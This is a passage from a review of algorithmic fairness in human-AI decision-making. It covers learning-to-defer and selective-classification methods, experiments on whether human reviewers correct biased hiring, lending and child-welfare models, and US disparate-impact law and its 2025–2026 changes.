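None of these triggers considers who will review the case. If an applicant is as hard for the loan officer to judge as for the model, a referral takes time and gains nothing. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2018) proposed learning to defer, which trains the model and the referral rule together. Write $m(x)$ for the model's decision on case $x$, $h(x)$ for the person's, and $r(x)=1$ for a referral. In a standard form, the objective is

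$$\min_{m,\,r}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-r(x))\,\ell\big(y, m(x)\big) + r(x)\big(\ell(y, h(x)) + c\big)\Big]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss from a wrong decision and $c$ is the cost of a review. The best rule refers a case when the person's expected loss plus $c$ is smaller than the model's expected loss. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) replaced the yes/no referral choice with a smooth stand-in that ordinary training can handle and that leads to the best rule if there is enough data.

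Suppose a loan officer is right about 70% of applicants at every score. The model is wrong about 40% of applicants in the middle score bands and 20% in the outer ones, so the rule refers the middle bands to the officer as long as a review costs less than a tenth as much as a wrong decision. If the officer is instead right about only 55% of applicants in group B, and still 70% in group A, the rule refers 50 people from A and nobody from B, and accuracy is 75% in A and 70% in B.

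Madras and colleagues penalize differences between groups in false positive and false negative rates. In *Classification with abstention but without disparities*, Schreuder and Chzhen (2021) object that this approach doesn't let the operator directly control the number of referrals.

The training data must also include the person's own decisions, which are expensive to collect, so researchers often simulate them. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on four sets of medical images. On images of skin lesions, learning to defer with a fairness penalty scored 94.0 on a summary of accuracy across all levels of clinician involvement. A leading method without a fairness term scored 91.6, and the paper's own system, which can also combine the model's answer with the clinician's, scored 97.6.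 But the simulated clinicians made mistakes at random, and on three of the four datasets they were equally accurate on every kind of image. A referral rule could do well on those three just by finding the images on which the model was weak, so the test is weak evidence of whether it could find the cases a real clinician judges better than the model.

### How referrals can widen a gap

Referring everyone at 0.4 and 0.6, as in the earlier example, raises accuracy on the remaining cases from 70% to 80% in both groups. But the approval gap among automated decisions grows from 30 to 40 points, because the lender has removed the middle bands, where the gap was only 20 points.

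Equal accuracy in the two groups also hides differences between people who would repay and people who wouldn't.

| Group | Accuracy with no referrals | Accuracy on cases the model keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers in A | 83% | 94% |
| Defaulters in B | 78% | 86% |
| Repayers in B | 61% | 73% |
| Defaulters in A | 50% | 50% |

The model was worst at identifying defaulters in A, and referrals don't improve its accuracy on them at all.

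In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found the same pattern in five image and text datasets. In selective classification, a model decides only the cases on which it is confident enough. The researchers grouped cases by the correct answer and by a feature the model might use as a shortcut. In chest X-rays, for example, fluid around the lung often appears with a chest tube, which is used to treat it. A model that looks for the tube will miss the fluid in untreated patients.

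Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models decided fewer cases. For the group each model had been worst at, the results varied:

| Dataset | Task | Accuracy for the worst group as referrals increased |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Hair colour in photographs | Fell |
| Waterbirds | Water or land bird | Rose and fell |
| CheXpert-device | Fluid around the lung | Rose and fell |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Rose and fell |
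| MultiNLI | Whether one sentence implies another | Rose slowly |

On MultiNLI, when half of all cases were referred to a person, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% for the worst group, while it rose from 77% to 95% for the second-worst group. On CelebA, where the worst group was typically blond men, the model was more likely to be wrong about them when it was more confident.

Jones and colleagues explain this with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. (They measure confidence from zero, for a score of 0.5.) If $F(\tau)$ is the share of a group with a margin of at most $\tau$, and the model keeps only cases with confidence of at least $\tau$, its accuracy on that group is

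$$A(\tau) = \frac{1 - F(\tau)}{F(-\tau) + 1 - F(\tau)}$$

They prove that for symmetric margins with a fairly common shape, such as a bell curve, accuracy rises with $\tau$ if the model is right about at least half of the group at $\tau = 0$, and falls otherwise. Take bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. If the mean margin is 1, raising $\tau$ from 0 to 1 increases accuracy from 84% to 96%. If the mean is −0.25, the same change reduces accuracy from 40% to 32%. At $\tau = 0$, the model is right about exactly half of the lender's defaulters in A, so its accuracy on them stays at 50% as $\tau$ rises.

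A group can also fall further behind when the model is right about most of it. Jones and colleagues compare each model with an imaginary one that keeps the same numbers of right and wrong decisions but spreads them across groups at random. If the model is right about more than half of every group, the worst group can match this benchmark at every cutoff only if

$$\frac{f_{\text{others}}(0)}{f_{\text{worst}}(0)} \le \frac{1 - A_{\text{others}}(0)}{1 - A_{\text{worst}}(0)}$$

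where $f(0)$ is the density of a group's margins at zero. If the model is wrong about 40% of the worst group and 10% of everyone else, the right-hand side is 0.25. The worst group then needs at least four times the density of borderline cases, and a model that is confidently wrong about a group won't have that. On all five datasets, the worst group did worse than the benchmark.

The researchers chose datasets on which earlier models had relied on shortcuts, and they strengthened the shortcut in the X-ray data. Their results are good evidence that referrals can harm a group, but they don't show how often this happens. When the researchers trained models to minimise loss on the worst-off group, accuracy for that group rose consistently as referrals increased. This method requires group labels during training, but not when the model makes decisions.

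Rosenblatt and Witter asked a related question about demographic parity, using five standard datasets. These are some of their results for ACSIncome:

| Method | Error rate | Gap in positive rates | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referrals | 22% | 0.18 | 100% |
| Random referrals | 22% | 0.17 | 88% |
| Referral by model disagreement | 19% | 0.19 | 89% |
| Referral by predicted probability | 18% | 0.19 | 83% |
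| Group thresholds for parity | 23% | 0.03 | 100% |

Referrals reduced errors but did not reduce the gap. Across the datasets, they changed the gap about as unpredictably as referring people at random did.

### Fixing each group's referral rate

Schreuder and Chzhen require parity, meaning equal approval rates across groups among the cases not referred to a person. The operator sets the share of each group to refer, and the method finds the most accurate decisions that meet this requirement. In each group, it refers the cases whose scores fall within a band, and the position of the band depends on the group.

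Start with the thresholds that give each of the lender's groups 55 loans. A lottery refuses 15 people who score 0.6 in A and 15 who score 0.4 in B. If the lender refers those 30 people instead, the model approves 55 of the remaining 85 in each group, and accuracy returns to 70%. With more referrals, the best results are:

| Share of each group referred | Accuracy on the rest, no parity | Accuracy on the rest, with parity |
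|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 67% |
| 15% | 72% | 70% |
| 30% | 74% | 74% |
| 50% | 80% | 76% |

At a referral rate of 30%, parity does not reduce accuracy. The lender refers everyone who scores 0.6 in A and everyone who scores 0.4 in B. But if the loan officers then approved the 0.6s and refused the 0.4s, as the original model did, the final approval rates would be 70% and 40%, and the whole 30-point gap would return. Schreuder and Chzhen assume that reviewers are accurate and fair, and warn operators not to overlook this assumption. The method also treats people with equal scores differently, since someone who scores 0.6 gets a loan immediately in B but has to wait for a review in A.

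The experiments used referral rates from 1% to 20% on the Adult dataset and on German credit data, with sex as the protected attribute. On Adult, moderate referral rates were enough to match or exceed the original model's accuracy while satisfying parity. On the German data, 1% was enough. But each German test set had only 200 people, so 1% means two referrals, which can change accuracy by less than a point. Enforcing parity must therefore have reduced accuracy very little on the German data, even before any referrals.

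The guarantees hold for any model but require a lot of data. With 1,000 people per group and 95% confidence, each group's referral rate will be within 8 percentage points of its target, but the bound on the parity gap is above 1, which is uninformative because the gap can never exceed 1.

### Referring only when the data rule out both answers

O'Neill and Costello argue that referring cases to a person when the model's confidence is low penalises small groups, for which the model has little data. In the Adult dataset, 37% of non-white people share their exact recorded profile with at most 24 others, compared with 9% of white people. Their method instead refers a profile to a person only if the data rule out both possible answers.

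Suppose $T$ of the $N$ people with the same profile had a positive outcome. Starting with no view about the true rate, the number $K$ of positive outcomes in a new group of the same size follows

$$K \sim \text{BetaBinomial}(N,\; T+1,\; N-T+1)$$

The method has to treat people with identical profiles alike, so it can predict only that all of them are positive or that none are. It rejects a prediction if that outcome would be extremely unlikely. If 3 of 6 people are positive, there is a 5% chance that a new group would have no positives, so the method rejects neither prediction and chooses the one that best fits the larger groups these people belong to. If 51 of 100 are positive, it rejects both predictions and refers the profile to a person.

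The method referred about 10% of people in the COMPAS data, 11% in a bank marketing dataset and 50% in Adult. O'Neill and Costello think the Adult figure is high because the recorded variables are too limited for reliable predictions, but the strictness of the test is probably another reason. Suppose 400 applicants have identical files and 320 of them repay. Approving all 400 would be right 80% of the time, but the method would refer them all because the data rule out a group in which everyone repays. If there were only 40 applicants and 32 repaid, it would approve everyone. Referrals therefore increase as the lender collects more data, even if the repayment rate stays the same.

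The method was 78% accurate on the COMPAS cases it kept, compared with 67% to 69% for three other models. However, it had used the outcomes of everyone in the test, while the other models had trained on 80% of the data. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well the method would do with new defendants.

### Withholding a prediction or flagging it

In some systems a person makes every decision and normally sees the model's prediction first. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to handle an uncertain prediction. The system can withhold it, so that the person decides unaided, or show it with a yellow flag that prompts the person to decide more slowly and carefully.

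Withholding uncertain scores sends some applicants to manual review, where waits are longer and decisions vary more between loan officers. If the model has less data on one group, more of its members will go through manual review, so two equally creditworthy applicants could be treated differently just because they belong to different groups. Withholding also deprives the officer of a score that may be useful even if it is uncertain. Showing the score with a flag avoids both problems, but an officer might treat the flag as a reason to refuse someone the model would have approved. If this happened more often in one group, the flag would harm that group.

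Sargeant and colleagues prefer the flag, mainly on legal grounds, but say it is uncertain whether flags improve decisions. They ran no experiment, and they call for research on whether flags lead to different override rates across groups. Flags also have to be rare enough for people to keep noticing them. If this lender flagged every score of 0.4 or 0.6, half of its files would have a flag.

### Reviewers' time and applicants' waits

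Suppose the lender receives 10,000 applications a month and each review takes 20 minutes. An officer who reviews files for six hours a day, 20 days a month, can complete 360.

| Share referred | Reviews per month | Officers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 1.4 |
| 15% | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| 30% | 3,000 | 8.3 |
| 50% | 5,000 | 13.9 |

With five officers, the lender could handle the 15% of applicants whose referral restores its accuracy under parity. If it referred half of all applicants, the backlog would grow by 3,200 files a month. After three months it would be 9,600 files, or more than five months of work. To keep up, the five officers would have to spend less time on each file.

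A fixed confidence cutoff doesn't limit how many cases go to reviewers, so a new broker who sends many middle-scoring applicants could overwhelm them. A cap on referrals prevents this. Zhang and colleagues build one into training by setting a minimum share of cases for the model to handle.

Even when two groups are referred at the same rate, repayers in one group can be more likely to wait for a review. When the lender refers everyone at 0.4 and 0.6, 43% of the repayers in A have to wait, compared with 52% in B. In A, 53% of repayers get a loan immediately, compared with 35% in B.

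A referral can also help or hurt the applicant, depending on what the model would have decided. Of the 50 people referred from A, the model would have approved 30, who now face a delay and possibly a refusal. Of the 50 referred from B, it would have approved 20 and refused 30, who now get a second chance. Schreuder and Chzhen suggest that an operator could refer more people from a disadvantaged group so that more of them get a human decision. That would help applicants the model was going to refuse but hurt those it was going to approve.

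## What reviewers do with the cases they receive

Referring a case to a person helps only if the person decides it better than the model would have. EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and the EDPS (2025), the EU's data protection supervisor, calls oversight effective only if it improves outcomes. In experiments, reviewers have mostly failed to correct a model's bias, though studies of child protection agencies are more encouraging.

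### Professionals with a fair or a discriminatory model

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested professionals who make hiring and lending decisions. First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany did sums for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan, saw it triple in value and chose how much to pay back.

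The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from just over 91% to just under 85%.

Next, 1,411 professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third decided without a model, a third saw grades from a generic model and a third saw grades from a fair model. The researchers told those who saw grades which kind of model they had, and warned those with a generic model that relying on it could lead to discrimination.

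The professionals followed both kinds of model equally often, but neither closely. Even when the grades favoured one applicant by the widest margin, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), shows what they gave up, measuring bankers' results in points repaid on a loan of 100 and recruiters' results in the number of correct sums.

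| Model | Bankers' own choices | If they had followed the model | Recruiters' own choices | If they had followed the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 109 | – | 59 | – |
| Generic | 110 | 120 | 60 | 65 |
| Fair | 107 | 115 | 60 | 61 |

(The models had probably trained on these same applicants, which would make their advice look better than it would be for new ones.)

The generic models' influence was weak, but it changed who got chosen. Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. According to the 2024 paper, the preference for women disappeared with a fair model and became a preference for men with a generic one. The fuller report is less consistent. Its detailed results show only a smaller bias against men overall, which reversed among male professionals.

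Nationality bias was harder to remove. The generic models reduced the number of Italians chosen, even by Italian professionals, who had shown no bias against Italians when they decided alone. German professionals still preferred Germans when they used a fair model that ignored nationality.

The researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals. They saw their role as representing their employer, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines even when these conflicted with their own view of fairness. They believed they could judge soft qualities, such as how someone came across in an interview, better than a model could. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and complained that they got no feedback on whether their decisions were right. Thirteen volunteers are too few to show how common these views are, but the interviews suggest that a reviewer could notice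 a bias and let it stand because it seems to suit the company.

### Biased résumé recommendations

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found that people followed recommendations much more closely. They asked 528 people in the United States to choose three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds, with different recommendations each time. Two candidates were white, and another two were either both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. These four had equally good résumés, and the fifth candidate was unqualified.

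The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations. For moderate bias, they copied the rates at which three real language models had preferred one race, or reversed them. For severe bias, they recommended candidates of only one race. Anyone who picked three of the four qualified candidates had to favour one race by two to one. These are the results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager:

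| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Participants' choices favouring white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

Results for low-status jobs, such as housekeeper, were similar. Under severe bias, participants favoured white candidates in 85% or 14% of rounds, depending on the direction of the bias.

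Participants who rated the AI's recommendations as poor had only limited protection from its bias. Severe bias against white candidates for high-status jobs still lowered their chance of favouring white candidates by 45 percentage points.

This result probably differs from the Joint Research Centre's because of the candidates. Wilson and colleagues made the four résumés equally good, so following the AI was an easy way to break a tie. The European professionals compared applicants who differed in education, income and age, and they had opinions about all three. The 90% figure is therefore a poor guide to how often recruiters would follow an AI that recommended a clearly weaker candidate. It may better predict their choices in the middle of a large pile of applications, where many candidates are about equally good.

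### Deference or the reviewer's own preferences

Deference to the machine is the best explanation for the résumé results. Participants copied bias in both directions, which people acting on a fixed racial preference would not do. Their hiring experience, their stated beliefs about race and status, and their scores on an implicit association test didn't help predict their choices either. (The test measures unconscious associations by how fast people sort words and pictures.)

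The European professionals relied more on their own preferences. Before seeing any applicants, they had stated which gender and nationality they preferred and how much each mattered. These preferences predicted their choices about equally well whether they used a fair model, a generic one or none. A fair model therefore didn't stop reviewers from adding their own bias, but it also didn't help them discriminate more precisely, as some researchers had feared it would.

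The two causes could also reinforce each other, if reviewers follow a model mainly when it agrees with them. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this happened, and the generic models did influence male reviewers more than female reviewers to choose men. On nationality, however, the fuller report contradicts itself, describing the shift against Italians first as larger among Italian professionals and later as larger among Germans.

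Earlier experiments on criminal risk scores were also inconclusive. According to *Do I Look Like a Criminal?* (2020), Green and Chen found that online participants who saw a risk score were more likely to predict a higher risk of reoffending for Black defendants. Dressel and Farid, who also recruited participants online, found no effect of race on people's predictions.

### Lopsided referrals

Reviewers can also make mistakes because of the mix of cases they receive. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) first tested which cases three common deferral rules send to reviewers. In one set of chest X-rays, 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the rules referred 10% of all X-rays, they referred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung.

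In three other datasets, the researchers removed training examples of one class, and the rules then referred more cases of that class. In pictures of galaxies, for example, that class rose from about half of the referred cases to about 90% under two of the rules and 67% under the third.

The second part of the study tested how people handle such a set of cases. The researchers asked 226 people to label 150 galaxy pictures as smooth or not smooth, without telling them whether their answers were right. The share of smooth pictures was 10%, 50% or 90%, depending on the participant.

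| Share of smooth galaxies in the pile | Accuracy on smooth galaxies |
|---|---|
| 10% | 79% |
| 50% | 72% |
| 90% | 62% |

Accuracy on the other galaxies showed the reverse pattern, so people did worse on whichever class was more common. This is the opposite of airport screening, where people who rarely see a weapon tend to miss it. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that participants expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the lopsided piles, a change of answer was more likely to be wrong after a long run of identical answers, which fits this explanation. But the researchers ran this analysis after seeing the main result, so it needs a separate test.

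Referring more cases of a rare class doesn't always make them the majority of what reviewers receive. If 3.2% of new X-rays show a collapsed lung, only 12% to 16% of those referred under the rules above would show one. Reviewers affected in the same way as the galaxy participants would then err mostly by seeing a collapsed lung where there is none. In a fraud unit that receives mostly honest claims, the same mistake would mean accusing honest people. The lender is less exposed to this problem, because half of the 100 applicants in its middle score bands would repay.

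### Overrides in child protection

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compares the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy of investigating every child whose score was high. The comparison excludes cases in which the workers had no choice.

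| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| The score alone | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Workers who see the score | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

Stapleton and colleagues conclude that the workers reduced the algorithm's racial disparity. The workers' decisions were less unequal than the score alone would have produced. However, the first and last rows are almost identical, so the workers may have continued to decide much as they had before, without identifying which scores were wrong.

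It is also unclear whether the workers or the score was more accurate. In the original analysis, the score was ahead by 4.5 points, but with corrected data from the county, the workers were ahead by 2. An investigation can also affect whether a child is later placed in foster care, which is the outcome the score predicts.

In other research on the county, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) found that workers' willingness to follow the score did not differ by race in a way that would add to past injustice. But *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) found that workers had little information about how the tool worked, and that some made a game of figuring it out together.

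The strongest evidence for human discretion comes from a randomised trial in a Colorado county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Between November 2020 and March 2022, teams of about five social workers discussed reports involving 4,681 children. For about half of the families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for each child's risk of removal to foster care within two years. They were free to ignore the score, but they consulted it in at least 73% of decisions.

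Children in the group with scores later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. That result narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.068), but the improvement in a combined index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment meets it (p = 0.046). The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall.

Teams with access to the scores were no more likely to investigate high-scoring children than teams without, so they didn't achieve their results by following the scores. Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers from having to piece together a family's history and let them concentrate on what had changed. Notes from the meetings support this, since teams with the score wrote more about family structure and recent changes.

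Without the score, Black children with below-median risk were 60 points more likely to face an investigation than other children at similar risk. With the score, the rates were about the same. The sample included only 170 Black children, so the size of this change is very uncertain. Gaps in children's health by race, ethnicity, sex and income also appeared to shrink, but the change was not statistically significant. In an earlier version of the paper, a software error made the combined result appear highly significant.

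The trial shows that a score can help workers, but not whether workers can correct a biased score. To examine that, Grimon and Mills estimate how the score would have performed alone. They find that workers with the score would probably have done better than the score alone, both in preventing harm and in avoiding excessive investigation of Hispanic and low-income children. This finding depends on their statistical assumptions because the trial had no group in which the score decided alone.

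One likely reason for the better results is that the workers had information the model didn't use. The Colorado score summarised a family's past and left out the new allegation, which the team had just heard. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the professionals saw the same facts about each applicant that the models used, so an override could add little except the professional's judgment of those facts. A loan officer who sees only the application file is in the same position, but one who can telephone the applicant's employer may improve on the score.

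### Remedies

Correcting the model has the best support of the measures researchers have tested. Neutral recommendations left résumé choices balanced, and the fair models removed the gender bias in the European experiment. Professionals who were warned that a model could discriminate followed it no less than a fair one and didn't rate it as less fair.

University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias dropped 13% when participants took the implicit association test before choosing candidates. The paper describes the result more cautiously, as a shift of about 13% toward candidates who don't fit the stereotype for a job, such as Black candidates for high-status jobs. Task order had a significant effect that depended on job status, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. Wilson and colleagues also report no effect of the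 test on how closely people followed the AI, so the test may change people's own preferences more than their deference to the AI.

In Colorado, the score improved equity more when larger teams used it. This could mean discussion helps, but the researchers didn't assign workers to teams at random, so something else about the larger teams might explain the difference.

Other proposals still need testing. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends setting clear guidelines for overrides and giving reviewers data on their own performance and possible biases. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that most of the cases they receive may call for the same answer. That would be easy to try, but reviewers who expect mostly one answer might start to miss cases that call for the other.

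### Finding a pattern in the reviews

Even a careful reviewer can't see a group gap in a single case. In the résumé study, an unbiased AI that picked two of the four equally qualified candidates at random would pick two of the same race a third of the time, so a participant who saw one severely biased list had little reason to suspect anything. Five lists in a row that recommended only white candidates would be suspicious, because that would happen by chance about once in 7,800 times. But if five recruiters each saw one of those lists, none of them would notice the pattern.

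Reviewers' own biases are just as hard to spot. Suppose the lender sends its 100 applicants with scores of 0.4 and 0.6 to loan officers, along with the model's recommendations.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Model recommends approval | 30 | 20 |
| Officers refuse anyway | 3 | 2 |
| Model recommends refusal | 20 | 30 |
| Officers approve anyway | 4 | 0 |
| Final approvals among referred applicants | 31 | 18 |

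Including the people the model approved automatically, 71 people in A and 38 in B get loans. Human review has widened the gap from 30 points to 33. Each of the nine overrides could have a sensible explanation in its file, so a manager who checked them one at a time might approve them all.

The problem appears only when someone compares override rates by group. The officers reversed 10% of the model's approvals in both groups, but they reversed 20% of its refusals in A and none in B. If those four reversals had fallen at random among the 50 refusals, all four would have been in A only about 2% of the time. The lender can make this comparison only if it records the model's recommendation, the officer's decision and the applicant's group for every referred case. From a log of final decisions alone, the lender could see that the gap had grown, but not whether the model or the officers had caused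 it.

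## What law forbids and requires

A lender that finds a gap between groups can't always close it in the most direct way, because US law recognises two kinds of discrimination and avoiding one can mean committing the other. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. Disparate impact means using a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages one group more than others, without a good enough business reason.

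With its original threshold of 0.5, the lender with 200 applicants approves group B at 0.57 times group A's rate, so a refused applicant in B could complain of disparate impact. If the lender moves to thresholds of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B, an applicant in A who scored 0.6 and lost the draw could complain of disparate treatment, because some people in B got loans with lower scores.

### Hiring tests

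The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, as Greenberg Traurig's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability* recounts. The company required a high-school diploma and passing scores on aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than white workers, and the company hadn't shown that they predicted job performance. In 1991 Congress wrote disparate-impact claims into Title VII, the part of the Civil Rights Act that covers employment.

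A disparate-impact case has up to three steps. First, the applicant must show that a rule disadvantages one group more than others. The employer must then show that the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would serve the employer's purpose while disadvantaging the group less.

The four-fifths rule is a rough test for the first step. Under the federal hiring guidelines of 1978, enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Agencies may also act on smaller gaps that are statistically and practically significant, and disregard larger gaps that are based on small numbers.

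Those exceptions matter because the ratio doesn't account for sample size. An employer that hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women has a ratio of 0.60, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.80. An employer that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,100 of 10,000 women passes with 0.82, although chance would almost never produce such a gap. Passing the test is therefore no defence to a discrimination claim, nor does failing it prove one. The guidelines cover only employment, so a lender that adopts the 0.80 cutoff is borrowing a convention from another field. The Justice Department's June 2026 opinion against the rule didn't change Title VII itself.

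The 1991 act also bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was reacting to the US Employment Service, which had ranked job seekers by percentile within their own racial group. Chzhen and colleagues' method for matching whole distributions starts with the same step. The ban therefore rules out both group thresholds and matched distributions for employment tests, however accurate they are. It is less clear whether a ranking of online profiles, such as LinkedIn's, counts as a test.

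An employer also can't discard a test simply because it dislikes the results. New Haven, Connecticut, threw out a firefighters' promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than minority candidates. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact case. But the Court accepted that, before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair chance.

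### Models that don't see the group

That distinction gives developers a legal argument for putting a fairness constraint into training. They use group labels while fitting the model, but the finished model never receives them. Two applicants with identical files get the same score, and nobody changes a result afterwards.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2018) reply, in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, that such a model can still treat similar people differently. In their example, an employer had hired on work experience alone, and women had less of it on average. A model trained to narrow the gap without seeing gender began to reward long hair, which had nothing to do with the job. This helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women.

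The same thing can happen to the lender. Suppose that at every score, 80% of people in B and 20% in A hold a certain shop's loyalty card, which is unrelated to repayment. A model that isn't given people's group could approve cardholders who score 0.4 or more and everyone else who scores 0.6 or more. It would approve 74 people in A and 64 in B, cutting the gap from 30 points to 10. But 4 people in A who score 0.4 would get loans because they hold the card, while 6 people in B with the same score would be refused for lacking it.

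Accuracy would fall from 70% to 67.2%. If the lender used group membership openly and approved 20 more people in B, it would reach the same 10-point gap with 68% accuracy. Lipton and colleagues conclude that separate group thresholds are the better tool because they reduce accuracy less and treat people in the same group with the same score alike. This is a strong argument about fairness, but a firm that can't legally use group thresholds can't act on it.

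It also weakens the legal argument for training constraints. Training gave the loyalty card weight only because people in B tend to hold it, so a rejected applicant in A could argue that the card was a proxy for group membership.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

The third step of a disparate-impact case suggests another route. A lender can train many models without the protected attribute, using different features and settings, and measure each one's accuracy and group gap. It then chooses the model with the smallest gap among those that predict about equally well. The lender needs group data to compare the models, but no applicant's score depends on group membership. The chosen model could still rely on something like the loyalty card, so the lender should check that each feature has a plausible connection to repayment.

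The best-known public test of this approach involved Upstart, a company whose model helps banks decide on personal loans. In 2020 Upstart agreed with two advocacy groups, the NAACP Legal Defense Fund and the Student Borrower Protection Center, to let the civil rights law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending. The firm found that Black applicants were approved at lower rates than white applicants and identified an alternative model that would have narrowed the difference. In its final report, in 2024, the firm described an impasse with Upstart over how much predictive accuracy an alternative could lose and still count as viable.

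One answer is to treat two models as equal if the test data show no statistically significant difference between them. Suppose the lender's model is right 70.0% of the time and the alternative 69.6%, and they disagree on a tenth of applicants. In a test on 5,000 people, the standard error of the difference is 0.45 points, so the 0.4-point loss could easily be chance. In a test on 500,000 people, the standard error is under 0.05 points, and the loss is clearly real. This standard would allow a small lender to switch to the alternative but give a large one grounds to refuse, although the models are the same. A fixed limit on lost accuracy or profit would avoid that, but somebody would have to choose the limit.

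### Federal policy since 2025

President Trump's April 2025 order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It directed agencies to give low priority to enforcing this liability, including under Title VII, and to review pending cases and existing consent judgments. It also directed the attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state laws that impose disparate-impact liability.

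Several agencies acted on it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, stopped examining them for disparate impact in July 2025. In September the Associated Press reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission would close workers' complaints based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations it funds.

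The largest change for lenders came from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, known as Regulation B. Since 1977, Regulation B had included a disparate-impact test, under which a neutral practice with unequal effects could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that no less unequal practice could meet as well. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) deletes that test and states that the act doesn't provide for it. The change had an effective date of 21 July 2026. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) notes that the bureau had already told Congress it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement.

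The bureau's main argument rests on the wording of the credit act. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws with phrases such as "otherwise adversely affect", which refer to the results of an action, and the act has no such phrase. Opponents cited an instruction in a 1976 Senate report for courts to use *Griggs* as a guide. The bureau considered the report too weak to override the text.

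The bureau also argued that fear of liability pushes lenders to consider race and sex in order to balance their results. Opponents replied that it had given no example of a lender doing so, and that lending to one person doesn't prevent another from getting a loan. The second reply is wrong when a lender has a fixed budget: if our lender has money for 110 loans, every extra loan in group B means one fewer in group A. But the bureau's concern applies much more to group thresholds, which Regulation B already prohibited, than to a search among models that ignore group membership.

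That prohibition remains. A credit-scoring system may not use any protected attribute except age, and it may not count old age against an applicant. Until 2026, a for-profit lender could run a special programme for people of a particular race or sex who would otherwise struggle to get credit. The new rule bars such programmes from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who is eligible.

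The rule still treats a neutral criterion as discriminatory if a lender designs or applies it as a proxy with the intention of "advantaging or disadvantaging" people by protected attribute. A critic could cite the word "advantaging" against the loyalty-card model. Lenders had asked the bureau to confirm that they could keep estimating applicants' race to check their own decisions. The bureau declined to add this to the rule, saying that it was too detailed for a regulation and that the bureau had no authority over other anti-discrimination laws.

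Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) notes that many residential mortgage lenders can still be liable under the Fair Housing Act. Meta's settlement over housing ads was also based on that act.

| Decision | Law | Disparate-impact claims in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Title VII | Individuals can sue, but federal agencies give these claims low priority |
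| Mortgages and renting | Fair Housing Act | Individuals can sue, but federal agencies give these claims low priority |
| Credit cards, car loans, personal loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The CFPB rejects them, but courts may disagree |
| Lending in some states, such as New Jersey | State law | The CFPB's rule doesn't affect them |

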